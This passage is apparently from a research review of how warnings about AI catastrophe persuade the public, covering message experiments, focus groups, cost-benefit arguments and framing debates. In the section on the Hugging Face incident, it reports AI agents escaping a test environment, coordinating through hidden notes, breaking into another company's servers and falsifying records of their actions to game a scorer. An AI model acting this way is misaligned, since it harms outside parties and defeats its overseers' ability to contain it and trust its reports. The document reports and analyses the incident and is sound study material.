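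Human-like wording made very little difference. With both kinds of technology combined, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. Writing "the model processes" instead of "the model thinks" may be more accurate, but it probably won't make readers more or less concerned, at least after one session.

### An ordinary warning on a larger sample

Hou and colleagues chose alarming articles partly because of an earlier experiment by Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen, published in *Science Communication* in 2025. In May 2024, Palm's team gave one group of Americans a mock news article about the benefits of AI and another group one about its risks, each a little over 400 words long. A control group read only a short definition of AI. The three groups included about 3,000 people in total.

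The article about risks focused on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life more than on extinction. Its warnings included surveillance, medical care from unfeeling machines, and students who never learn to write. On seven-point scales, people who read it rated AI's future impact on these parts of life 0.80 points lower than the control group did, and their support for developing AI further was 0.67 points lower. The article about benefits raised the two measures by 0.40 and 0.24 points, respectively.

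The warning had a much smaller effect on views about regulation. Readers rated federal regulation of AI only 0.21 points more important than the control group did. Perhaps most people already thought regulation was important, or perhaps it is easier to make people dislike a technology than want a government agency to oversee it. Either way, a team that measured only attitudes toward AI would have greatly overestimated how much the article increased support for regulation.

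The comparison with the control group is flawed. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on either article, but they couldn't apply this filter to the control group, which had no article to read. The people left in the two article groups may have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since the two articles pushed opinion in opposite directions.

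Palm's team also described a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues that did mention extinction. Some participants read a one-sentence warning that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and could end humanity. Of those participants, 55 percent supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of those who read no message. Palm's team thought the sentence was too short to have much effect.

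### An hour with a speaker who expects extinction

The clearest test of an undiluted extinction message took place at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised objections, and took questions from the audience. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

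*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 percent before the event to 70 percent after it.

That exaggerates the change. People chose among seven ranges, and the person in the middle moved from the 40–60 percent range to the next one up, which the analysis treated as a jump of 20 points. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of the audience chose the same range both times. Newcomers to the subject changed their minds the most:

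| How much people had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing. The experts' average fell only because two of the ten lowered their estimates, so we can infer almost nothing from the drop about experts in general.

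Among people who chose to attend an evening talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, 93 percent already agreed beforehand that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. After the talk, 96 percent agreed, and the share who strongly agreed had risen from 73 to 85 percent.

There was also no control group, and people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just applauded. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and they may have been less convinced than the ones who stayed to fill in the second. Kestin and Soares acknowledged most of these problems, but as the moderator and the speaker, they had an interest in the result. The results are reasonable evidence that a long discussion of extinction can persuade interested newcomers, but not evidence of how it would affect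 people who would never have come.

### Why extinction can lose the contest and still change minds

This is partly because the MaxDiff test compared messages with each other, while the experiments compared seeing a message with not seeing it. An extinction message could raise concern about AI and still rank below a message about jobs. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential threats also made people more likely to think AI could cause a disaster, and the fear article in Roniger's experiment increased support for a pause. Extinction messages therefore seem to have some effect, even if Trippenbach and colleagues are right that other themes appeal to more people.

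The two methods may also favor different messages. People asked to pick the most compelling message in a list may well pick the one that best expresses a worry they already have. Most Americans already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so a message about jobs has an advantage in a MaxDiff test but few people left to convince. An experiment that measures change favors a message that tells people something new. This would explain why the people at Harvard who knew least changed their views the most. If this is right, a campaign trying to activate existing worries should lead with jobs, but one trying to create a new belief might learn more from experiments than from MaxDiff.

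The length of the message could matter too. "AI may take your job" needs little explanation, but few people can work out from one sentence how a computer program would kill everyone. The doomsday packet had seven or eight pages to explain this, and Soares had an hour. Bingaman and colleagues used one sentence, which moved support for AI by three points. This is only a guess, because the studies differed in many other ways, but if it's right, extinction is a particularly poor subject for a slogan and is better suited to a book or a long interview.

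Extinction messages may also be weak partly because they sound remote. Palm's team cited an experiment by Choi (2023) in which people saw AI as riskier when they read that its effects would come soon rather than in the distant future. The messages about jobs and children described harms that people could imagine happening this year. If timing explains part of the difference, a warning about a cyberattack or an engineered virus next year could move people more than a warning about extinction at some unstated date.

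A message's theme may matter less for general concern than for the rankings. Clearer Thinking, an organization that studies reasoning and decision-making, asked people about 16 worries about AI and found that those who worried more about one, such as job losses, tended to worry more about the others. A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. This suggests that the audiences for different warnings overlap a good deal. It doesn't prove that making people more worried about one harm makes them more worried about the rest, because some people may just be more anxious or more suspicious of technology.

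A campaign can also use several themes at once. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a narrative that starts with current problems, ends with future ones, and worked with both liberals and conservatives in focus groups.

### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people a message about either extinction or a large disaster that humanity would survive, such as one caused by misuse, and then compares how the messages change what people believe or support. Campaigners who say one of these frames works better are therefore relying on indirect evidence.

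The MaxDiff test comes closest to a direct comparison of extinction and weapons messages. Its random selection put one of each in the same question about four times per respondent, and the weapons theme scored higher. This is some evidence in favor of misuse messages, but the test measured only which theme people preferred. Both themes could have had large effects on opinion, or none.

The other studies address this question less directly. Hoes and Gilardi compared extinction with present harms, and Roniger varied the emotional tone of articles about the same risks. The doomsday packet combined loss of control with misuse and job losses, so nobody can tell which part worked.

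A good experiment would test the effects of scale and cause separately. To test scale, two groups could read about terrorists who use AI to design a virus, which kills one person in ten in one version and everyone in the other. To test cause, two other groups could read about equally deadly disasters, one due to misuse of AI and one due to loss of control over it. All the articles should be equally long and propose the same law, and a control group should read something unrelated. The researchers should ask whether people understood the danger and support the law, give them a real petition to sign, and contact them again after a few weeks, since persuasion often fades.

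Such a study would need many participants, because the difference between two frightening messages is probably small. If 50 percent of one group and 55 percent of the other supported the law, researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With a control group of the same size, the comparison of scale alone would take about 4,700 people. An ordinary research team could recruit that many, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 for their third study.

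## What makes a warning about AI believable?

Most people can't check a warning about AI for themselves, so they have to judge it by who is speaking, whether anything similar has happened, and how earlier warnings turned out. In the summer of 2026, two rounds of focus groups provided a rough comparison between a warning that relied on famous speakers and one that relied on a real event.

### Executives in July, an incident in August

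Engagious, an American consultancy, held the groups on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to rate a script as they heard it. The script began with present problems, such as lost jobs, data centers and harm to children. It then moved on to future catastrophes, including people using AI to do enormous harm and AI threatening humanity on its own, and ended with regulation. Engagious expected that people who heard their own worries first would more readily accept unfamiliar ones.

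In July, the script argued for worrying about catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the script instead described how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect." Dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals.

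The comparison is suggestive at best. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and its summary gives neither group sizes nor dial scores. Sago's *Swing Voters Project, August 2025* (2025) describes an 11-member swing-voter group that Engagious ran with a partner a year earlier. If these groups were the same size, each round would have included about 22 conservatives, and a rise from 40 to 60 percent in the share convinced could easily be chance.

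Engagious also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, because users didn't think it was doing that to them, and replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. In the August script, it also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Because of these changes, and because the news also changed between rounds, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the incident.

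Engagious doesn't name a client, but its *Swing Voter Project* page says it tests and refines messages for companies and advocacy groups. Its summary calls the main script "pro-safety", so whoever paid for the work probably favors regulation. That is a reason to have someone independent repeat the work. However, a client who plans to use a script also needs to know where it fails, and Engagious did report that the July version fell short.

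Believing in catastrophe may not even be necessary for supporting regulation. In July, participants backed all six measures in the script whether or not they worried about future disasters. The measures were:

- testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
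- more say for citizens over data centers

Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that the rules would restrain the United States but not China, though most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

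Engagious also tested a script in favor of rapid AI development, and participants disbelieved many of its promises about longer lives, food production and economic growth.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It switched off some safeguards and ran GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model as tens of thousands of agents, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. Each agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a "flag", data proving it had succeeded. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible.

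On July 8, AI agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared service that supplied them with software. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety organization.

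According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used a previously unknown flaw in the software service to reach the internet. There they found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Between July 11 and 13 they gained administrator-level control of one cluster of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part in the break-in. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

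There had been earlier signs. Agents had left each other notes during training in May, and in late June a monitoring tool detected agents probing OpenAI's internal network. Staff looked into it and advised that the test could continue.

The agents were trying to pass the test. They had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would reject any flag obtained improperly. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

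Early accounts gave a somewhat different motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Engagious held its August groups before either investigation came out on August 26, so anyone writing a script then had only these early accounts. A campaign that bases a warning on a recent event has to be ready to correct that warning.

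### How far the incident supports a warning

The incident shows that AI agents can escape a test environment, cooperate on a large scale and break into another company without anyone telling them to, and that their developer can fail to notice for days. Safety researchers had long predicted that a capable system might pursue an ordinary goal by means its developer never wanted, and listeners now have a real example of this.

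The incident does not show that AI can kill large numbers of people, or that it would try to. No one died, and the agents came nowhere near meeting the requirements for human extinction that Vermeer's team at RAND listed. OpenAI also stresses that the agents lacked the safeguards of its public products and that it never intended to release the internal model behind most of the activity. Those are good reasons not to expect the same behavior from ChatGPT, but they are less reassuring about catastrophe, because a company's most capable models may be unreleased.

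The incident is also much better evidence for some warnings than for others. It was a loss of control, so it is weak evidence that terrorists could make a virus or a president could stage a coup. It is somewhat relevant to cyberattacks, since OpenAI warns that attackers may deliberately deploy similar groups of agents. However, the Engagious script followed the Hugging Face incident with a warning about people using AI to gain control over others, which the incident does not support.

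Legislators may also draw the wrong lesson from such an event. A commenter in the forum thread *lc's shortform* argues that an incident helps prevent existential disasters only if someone has already explained those disasters. Otherwise, the commenter says, governments will regulate cybersecurity and ignore loss of control. The August script supplied an explanation within minutes, but someone who sees only a headline about hacking doesn't get one.

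How much the incident proves also depends on who investigated it. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate and set the dates they could examine. The three investigators spent six days at its offices and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they said the agents were often unreliable. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the investigators said nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. A commenter in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a discussion of the report on LessWrong, called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get.

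The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a fuller inquiry should cover, among other things, whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances. For a warning about catastrophe, the answer would matter more than how the agents got into Hugging Face.

### When a company warns about its own product

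Psychologists usually divide a speaker's credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students the same articles but attributed them to different sources. One article, about whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, was credited to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, a net 23 percent of readers moved toward the article's position when they trusted the source, compared with 7 percent when they didn't. Four weeks later the difference had vanished, apparently because people remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. A dial test records reactions immediately, so it may exaggerate how much the choice of speaker matters in the long run.

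People also tend to believe speakers who argue against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a criminal could be persuasive when he called for prosecutors to have more power, but not when he called for them to have less. A company that describes its own product as dangerous might also seem to be arguing against its own interests.

A company's warning about AI is believable only if listeners think it goes against the company's interests. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) describes how both companies sharpened their warnings while preparing to sell shares to the public. They focused on the prospect of AI soon designing its own successors with little human help, which is alarming to voters but may sound like growth to investors. Critics called the warnings "fear-mongering" or a calculated move to win investors.

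Even AI executives accuse each other of using warnings to sell their products. According to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026), Amodei repeated his warning of a "serious employment crisis" right after his company unveiled a model so powerful that it gave only a few partners access. Altman called this "fear-based marketing". Keeping a product from most customers can be an expensive precaution or effective advertising, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Three months later, the first Engagious script presented Altman and Amodei as witnesses to the same danger.

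Marketing doesn't fully explain the warnings, because they can also hurt the companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described AI companies in September as panicking over public hostility and afraid that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the elections. People can also believe an executive's warning but reject his remedy. About half of the public think AI leaders who warn of extinction mean it, but in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), only 9 percent thought industry-drafted rules were mainly meant to protect the public.

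Engagious does not explain why the executives persuaded conservatives less than liberals. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that conservatives worry about political bias in chatbots, which may make them suspicious of the people who build these tools. That suspicion is unlikely to be the whole reason, because liberals also have complaints about Silicon Valley executives, and Musk is far more popular with Republicans than with Democrats.

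### Employees as messengers

An employee who resigns has less to gain from frightening people. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he resigned before his shares had vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of marketing. His warning had 142 million views on X, according to Axios, though a view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen.

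Coxon gave up money, which is good evidence that he was sincere but doesn't show that he was right. Axios pointed out that he had held a junior position for only four months. The Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger added expertise to the warning. But The Straits Times describes him as echoing it from inside the company, which makes him easier to accuse of serving its interests.

A warning from many employees is harder to dismiss than one from a single anxious person. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the workers asked Washington to help build a plan to slow AI down, which could cost their employers business. But people in the same industry read the same arguments and talk to each other, so their agreement is not 1,200 independent judgments.

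A messenger who impresses people in the field may not impress anyone else. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event about how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe. The crowd hooted when one speaker, the former Anthropic security engineer Jeffrey Ladish, came to the stage on inline skates. He has relevant experience, having left the company to do research that could help policymakers, but that audience already took the danger seriously. Engagious tried only executives as speakers, so its groups can't show whether a former employee, a general or a doctor would have persuaded conservatives as well as the incident seemed to.

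### Alarms that do not come true

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of a language model called GPT-2, saying that people might misuse it. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By later standards GPT-2 was very weak, and skeptics still bring it up when a company calls a new model too dangerous to release. The delay may have been a reasonable precaution, but it is hard to tell a precaution from a false alarm when the harm never happens.

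Research on weather warnings gives mixed evidence about whether false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied American tornadoes and found more deaths and injuries in places where a larger share of past warnings had been false, presumably because people there were slower to take shelter. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) asked residents of the South Carolina coast about two hurricanes that had threatened them in 1996, and found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether they evacuated. Tornado and hurricane warnings turn out to be right or wrong within hours or days, but a warning about AI can remain unresolved for decades, so people may tire of it before anyone knows whether it was right.

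It is also unclear what would count as a false alarm. If Hubinger is right that the chance of disaster within a decade is about 10 percent, there is about a 90 percent chance that the decade will pass without one. Suppose a listener initially thinks Hubinger's estimate is as likely to be right as the view that there is no danger at all. After ten quiet years, the listener should still give Hubinger's estimate a probability of 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or about 47 percent. In practice, many people would remember only that a scientist had predicted the end of the world and it hadn't come. But skeptics can fairly complain that a forecast is very hard to test if ten quiet years barely change the probability that it is right.

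People who warn about AI can partly answer that complaint by also predicting smaller events that would come sooner, such as agents breaking out of a test environment. A correct prediction would be evidence that they understand how AI systems behave, and a wrong one would give critics a fair reason to doubt them. Stating the probability also helps. "AI could end humanity this decade" is a common summary of warnings like Hubinger's, but it leaves out the 90 percent chance that it won't.

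### Science fiction as a help and a hindrance

After hearing about Hugging Face, participants in the August groups mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible*, *I, Robot*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The script had mentioned Hollywood first, so their answers aren't good evidence of what people think of unprompted. But some people already had such ideas. In Sago's group of Georgia swing voters a year earlier, one person worried that AI would "take over the world" and another that it "destroys humanity".

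Films like *The Terminator* can make the danger seem like fiction. The August script tried to address this by admitting that the danger sounds like a film and then describing a real incident. That may have worked better than avoiding the subject, since listeners who think of the films on their own may otherwise never hear an answer to the objection. Engagious did not test the admission separately from the incident.

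The films also suggest very different causes. In *2001*, a spaceship's computer kills crew members when they plan to disconnect it, which is fairly close to what safety researchers worry about. In *Maximum Overdrive*, trucks come to life when the Earth passes through a comet's tail. In *The Terminator*, a military computer sets out to exterminate humanity. Someone with that last film in mind would look for hatred or a plan of conquest, and would find neither in the agent that broke into Hugging Face. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

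## Should a public message lead with extinction, large-scale harm or present harm?

People disagree about which danger a public message should put first, in large part because they disagree about what governments should do. Someone who wants a worldwide halt to AI development needs listeners to believe in a danger big enough to justify one, but campaigners can ask for vaccines, audits or better network security without mentioning extinction.

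### Saying extinction plainly

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organized a statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the organizers as saying that it can be "difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks". They hoped one short sentence would make this easier.

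The statement proposed no policy, so people with very different estimates of the danger could sign it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it and kept building more powerful models.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which Soares leads, wants much more than a discussion. In its 2024 communications strategy, it argued roughly as follows:

1. If anyone builds AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control its aims, it will kill everyone.
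2. Only a worldwide halt to the development of frontier AI can prevent this.
3. Legislators normally bargain proposals down. They will pass and enforce a halt only if they understand that the alternative is the death of everyone, including their own children.
4. Milder warnings will not give them that understanding.

MIRI concluded that it should tell legislators, their advisers and the public exactly what it believes. Yudkowsky and Soares did so in their 2025 book, which states the extinction claim in its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI accepted that bluntness might lead to fewer invitations, but many other organizations were already taking the diplomatic approach, and it thought audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them.

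Campaigners disagree about whether milder warnings fail. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares describes an argument with a friend who helped draft SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules with real force. The friend thought the veto proved him wrong, because a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares drew the opposite lesson. Senator Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance had complained that AI regulation would help China or protect established companies, and their complaints suggested to him that politicians saw it as ordinary regulation of a new industry. He also thought it looked "fishy" to believe that everyone might die and then ask companies for annual reports.

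Soares admits that the episode fits both explanations. Newsom's signing of the milder SB 53 a year later favors the friend's explanation. But SB 53 doesn't stop anyone from building anything, so it is hardly a success by MIRI's standard. The two sides can't agree on what California's experience proves until they agree on whether a modest law is a step toward a halt or a substitute for one.

Soares also cites the reaction to the book. He and Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is impressive for a group that might have been skeptical, but the group was very small and was responding to a whole book rather than a slogan. Most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public.

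The first premise also limits who can honestly use MIRI's message. Soares advises people to say what they believe, which leads to the extinction frame only if they think extinction is the main danger. Someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance would have to say "this might kill everyone, though it probably won't". Someone whose main fear is a coup or an engineered virus would have to talk about that.

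### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that a government doesn't have to accept an unusual view about extinction to spend a lot on preventing catastrophes. They write partly for longtermists, who are especially concerned with how humanity's distant future turns out. Many longtermists share Parfit's view that extinction is so bad because humanity would lose its future.

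Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot base policy on that argument. Many voters reject its premise, and the argument would justify sacrifices that almost nobody would accept, such as cutting Social Security to pay for underground colonies. They argue instead from the value that people alive today place on their own safety, which American agencies already use to judge road and pollution rules.

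Their calculation covers AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and counts only events that would kill at least 5 billion people.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chance of such a catastrophe within 100 years (10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, 5% from nuclear war) | About 17% |
| Chance within the next decade, if the risk is constant | 1.85% |
| Average American's risk of dying in one this decade | About 1% |
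| Assumed reduction in the chance of catastrophe from a package of measures | 0.1 percentage points |
| American lives this would save on average | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Cost of the package | Less than $400 billion |

The $7 million is a low official figure for the "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks of death. Discounting gives less weight to later benefits. With the government's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3 percent discount rate and a 0.5-point reduction in risk, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

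The 0.1 points is the least certain number. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. That guess is plausible, and on their cautious assumptions the package would break even at about 0.06 points. But a country with a fifth of America's population would have a fifth as many citizens to protect, so the same package would be worth about $129 billion to it, far below the cost. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could share the cost.

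A more basic objection is that the argument is meant to avoid relying on longtermism, but its 10 percent estimate for AI comes from a longtermist, the philosopher Toby Ord. He combined a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20 percent chance that it would then cause an existential catastrophe. A voter who finds that scenario far-fetched will reject the number too. Ord's estimate also includes existential catastrophes that leave most people alive, whereas the calculation treats the full 10 percent as the chance of mass death.

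Shulman and Thornley reply that the conclusion often holds even if the risk is small. This argument works very well for pandemics. One estimate put the American cost of COVID-19 at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their proposed pandemic measures would cost. People can accept this without believing anything about extinction or AI. The same calculation can't be made for AI, because there is no past AI disaster to base a cost estimate on.

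The package is also mostly about pandemics. Its listed items total about $320 billion, of which roughly $300 billion would go to defenses such as vaccines, protective equipment and wastewater monitoring for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion, even though AI accounts for more than half of the estimated risk. A campaign that followed this argument closely would present AI mainly as one more reason to prepare for pandemics.

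Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, agrees with Shulman and Thornley that campaigners needn't appeal to future generations, but the message he recommends is closer to MIRI's. He would tell people who aren't philosophers that AI might kill them and everyone they know, which identifies an urgent problem without first asking them to care about the year 30,000.

*A Case Against Strong Longtermism* reports an objection to the shared moral premise from the forecaster Eli Lifland, who argues that if people ignore future generations, reducing existential risk isn't much more effective than the alternatives. This matters much less to a government, which can fund everything that is worth more than it costs, than to a donor choosing the best possible cause.

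William MacAskill, a philosopher who promotes longtermism, replied to Alexander by citing message tests by Rethink Priorities, in which the public responded considerably better to "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" than to "existential risk". The tests took place before ChatGPT made AI a common topic and did not include a message about AI risk, so they are a reason to avoid the word "existential" but not to avoid discussing the risk itself.

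The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, gives governments a more neutral vocabulary. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. These categories describe causes, so a speaker can explain how AI might do enormous harm without first settling whether it would cause human extinction.

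### Starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues share MIRI's fear of extinction but recommend nearly the opposite message. Their message test put jobs first and extinction last. They argue that legislators will not stand up to the technology lobby unless voters treat AI as an important issue. Warnings about extinction have not persuaded voters to do that, they say, but harm to jobs, children and relationships could. The laws voters would then demand could also reduce the larger risks.

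They use deaths linked to chatbots as an example. A legislature that wanted to prevent more of them might require four things:

- safety testing before a company releases a model
- independent audits
- legal liability for harm
- transparency, with protection for whistleblowers

Agencies and auditors set up for this purpose could later look for more dangerous abilities. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy. They call the comparison a heuristic, not a prediction, and admit that the plan could stall at age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans. It could also provoke a backlash if the industry managed to present the campaign as a moral panic.

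Their claim that public pressure is necessary is harder to defend. California passed SB 53 before their paper came out, and New York soon followed with the RAISE Act. Both laws explicitly address large-scale harm, and legislators passed them while AI ranked low among voters' concerns. Trippenbach and colleagues could reply that these laws require little of companies and that stronger ones would face much more resistance. This is plausible, but it narrows their claim. Legislators may need public pressure to pass rules that require more of companies, but not to pass every useful rule.

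The four measures may also do little to prevent catastrophe. Liability works only when a company can pay for the harm and a court still exists to make it pay. A test for harmful advice to teenagers is different from a test for help with a virus, although the same agency could learn to run both. Testing before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened while OpenAI was testing its models. A law that covered that danger would have to regulate what companies do with models inside their laboratories, and parents worried about chatbots have little reason to demand that.

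### Treating AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor would drop the existential frame. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Both technologies changed almost everything, but over decades, because businesses and governments had to learn to use them.

They argue that AI will spread slowly too, especially where mistakes have serious consequences, which gives people time to notice problems and respond. They expect organizations to keep control of AI with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. In their view, a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is speculative, and nobody can estimate its probability well enough to guide policy. They therefore think governments should concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from many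 kinds of harm, and avoid drastic measures that make sense only if superintelligence is coming.

They think restricting AI to a few trusted companies would make things worse, because it would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a handful of systems. They would also put many defenses against misuse outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show the model whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud when thousands of copies go out.

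The Hugging Face incident weakens the claim that slow adoption gives people time. OpenAI's agents attacked another company using an unreleased model that no hospital or bank had adopted. If the most dangerous systems can do harm from inside a laboratory, caution in the rest of the economy doesn't help much. A defender of the essay could reply that the agents exploited ordinary security failures and that people then responded. This is true, and it supports spending more on security, but it shows only that people could recover from this incident, and nobody would be left to recover from extinction.

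Despite the difference in tone, this approach overlaps with Shulman and Thornley's. Vaccines, protective equipment and early detection of pathogens are forms of resilience. People who put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent and people who refuse to give a number could support most of the same $320 billion package.

### The remedy each message suggests

A message about AI also tells listeners, directly or by implication, what kind of solution to look for.

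| Message leads with | Remedies it suggests | What those remedies could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | An international agreement to halt development, and the means to enforce it | Biased or harmful systems already in use |
| Large-scale misuse | Restricted access to dangerous models, pandemic defenses, protection of power and water systems | AI that disobeys its own developer, and a coup by people with privileged access |
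| Present harms | Rules for chatbots used by children, protection and retraining for workers, audits, liability | Dangerous models that a company never releases |
| A normal technology | Resilience, competition, better security, monitoring | A catastrophe too fast or too large to recover from |

The match between harm and remedy is closest for extinction. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favors building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery needed to restrict dangerous AI development internationally, with a coordinated halt to follow later. Such a proposal would make little sense as a way to prevent unfair hiring decisions. Yet the executives who signed the 2023 statement evidently believed they could keep developing AI despite a risk of extinction, so even this frame doesn't determine the remedy. Listeners who hear only about extinction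 might conclude that a responsible company should build advanced AI before others do.

Cost-benefit analysis can also support drastic measures if the estimated benefits are large enough. Under Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, reducing the chance of catastrophe this decade by one percentage point would be worth about $6.5 trillion to Americans. A temporary halt might cost less than that. MIRI disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether a halt would reduce the risk that much, and choosing a message cannot settle that factual question.

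### Does support carry over?

MacAskill warned in his reply to Alexander about campaigns that promote a means instead of the goal behind it. Advocates for animals sometimes tell people to eat less meat for their health. Some of those people may switch from beef to chicken, since the health argument gives them no reason to care which animals they eat. That switch is bad for animals because it takes many more chickens to provide the same amount of meat.

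Something similar could happen with AI. Someone who joined a campaign because of job losses might be satisfied with retraining and unemployment pay. A parent might be satisfied with age checks. A person frightened of terrorists might want the government to keep the best models for itself, which people who worry about coups would dislike. Leading with extinction could also backfire. In MacAskill's example, a listener becomes convinced that AI is enormously powerful, decides that the benefits to people alive today outweigh a small risk of disaster, and starts campaigning for faster development.

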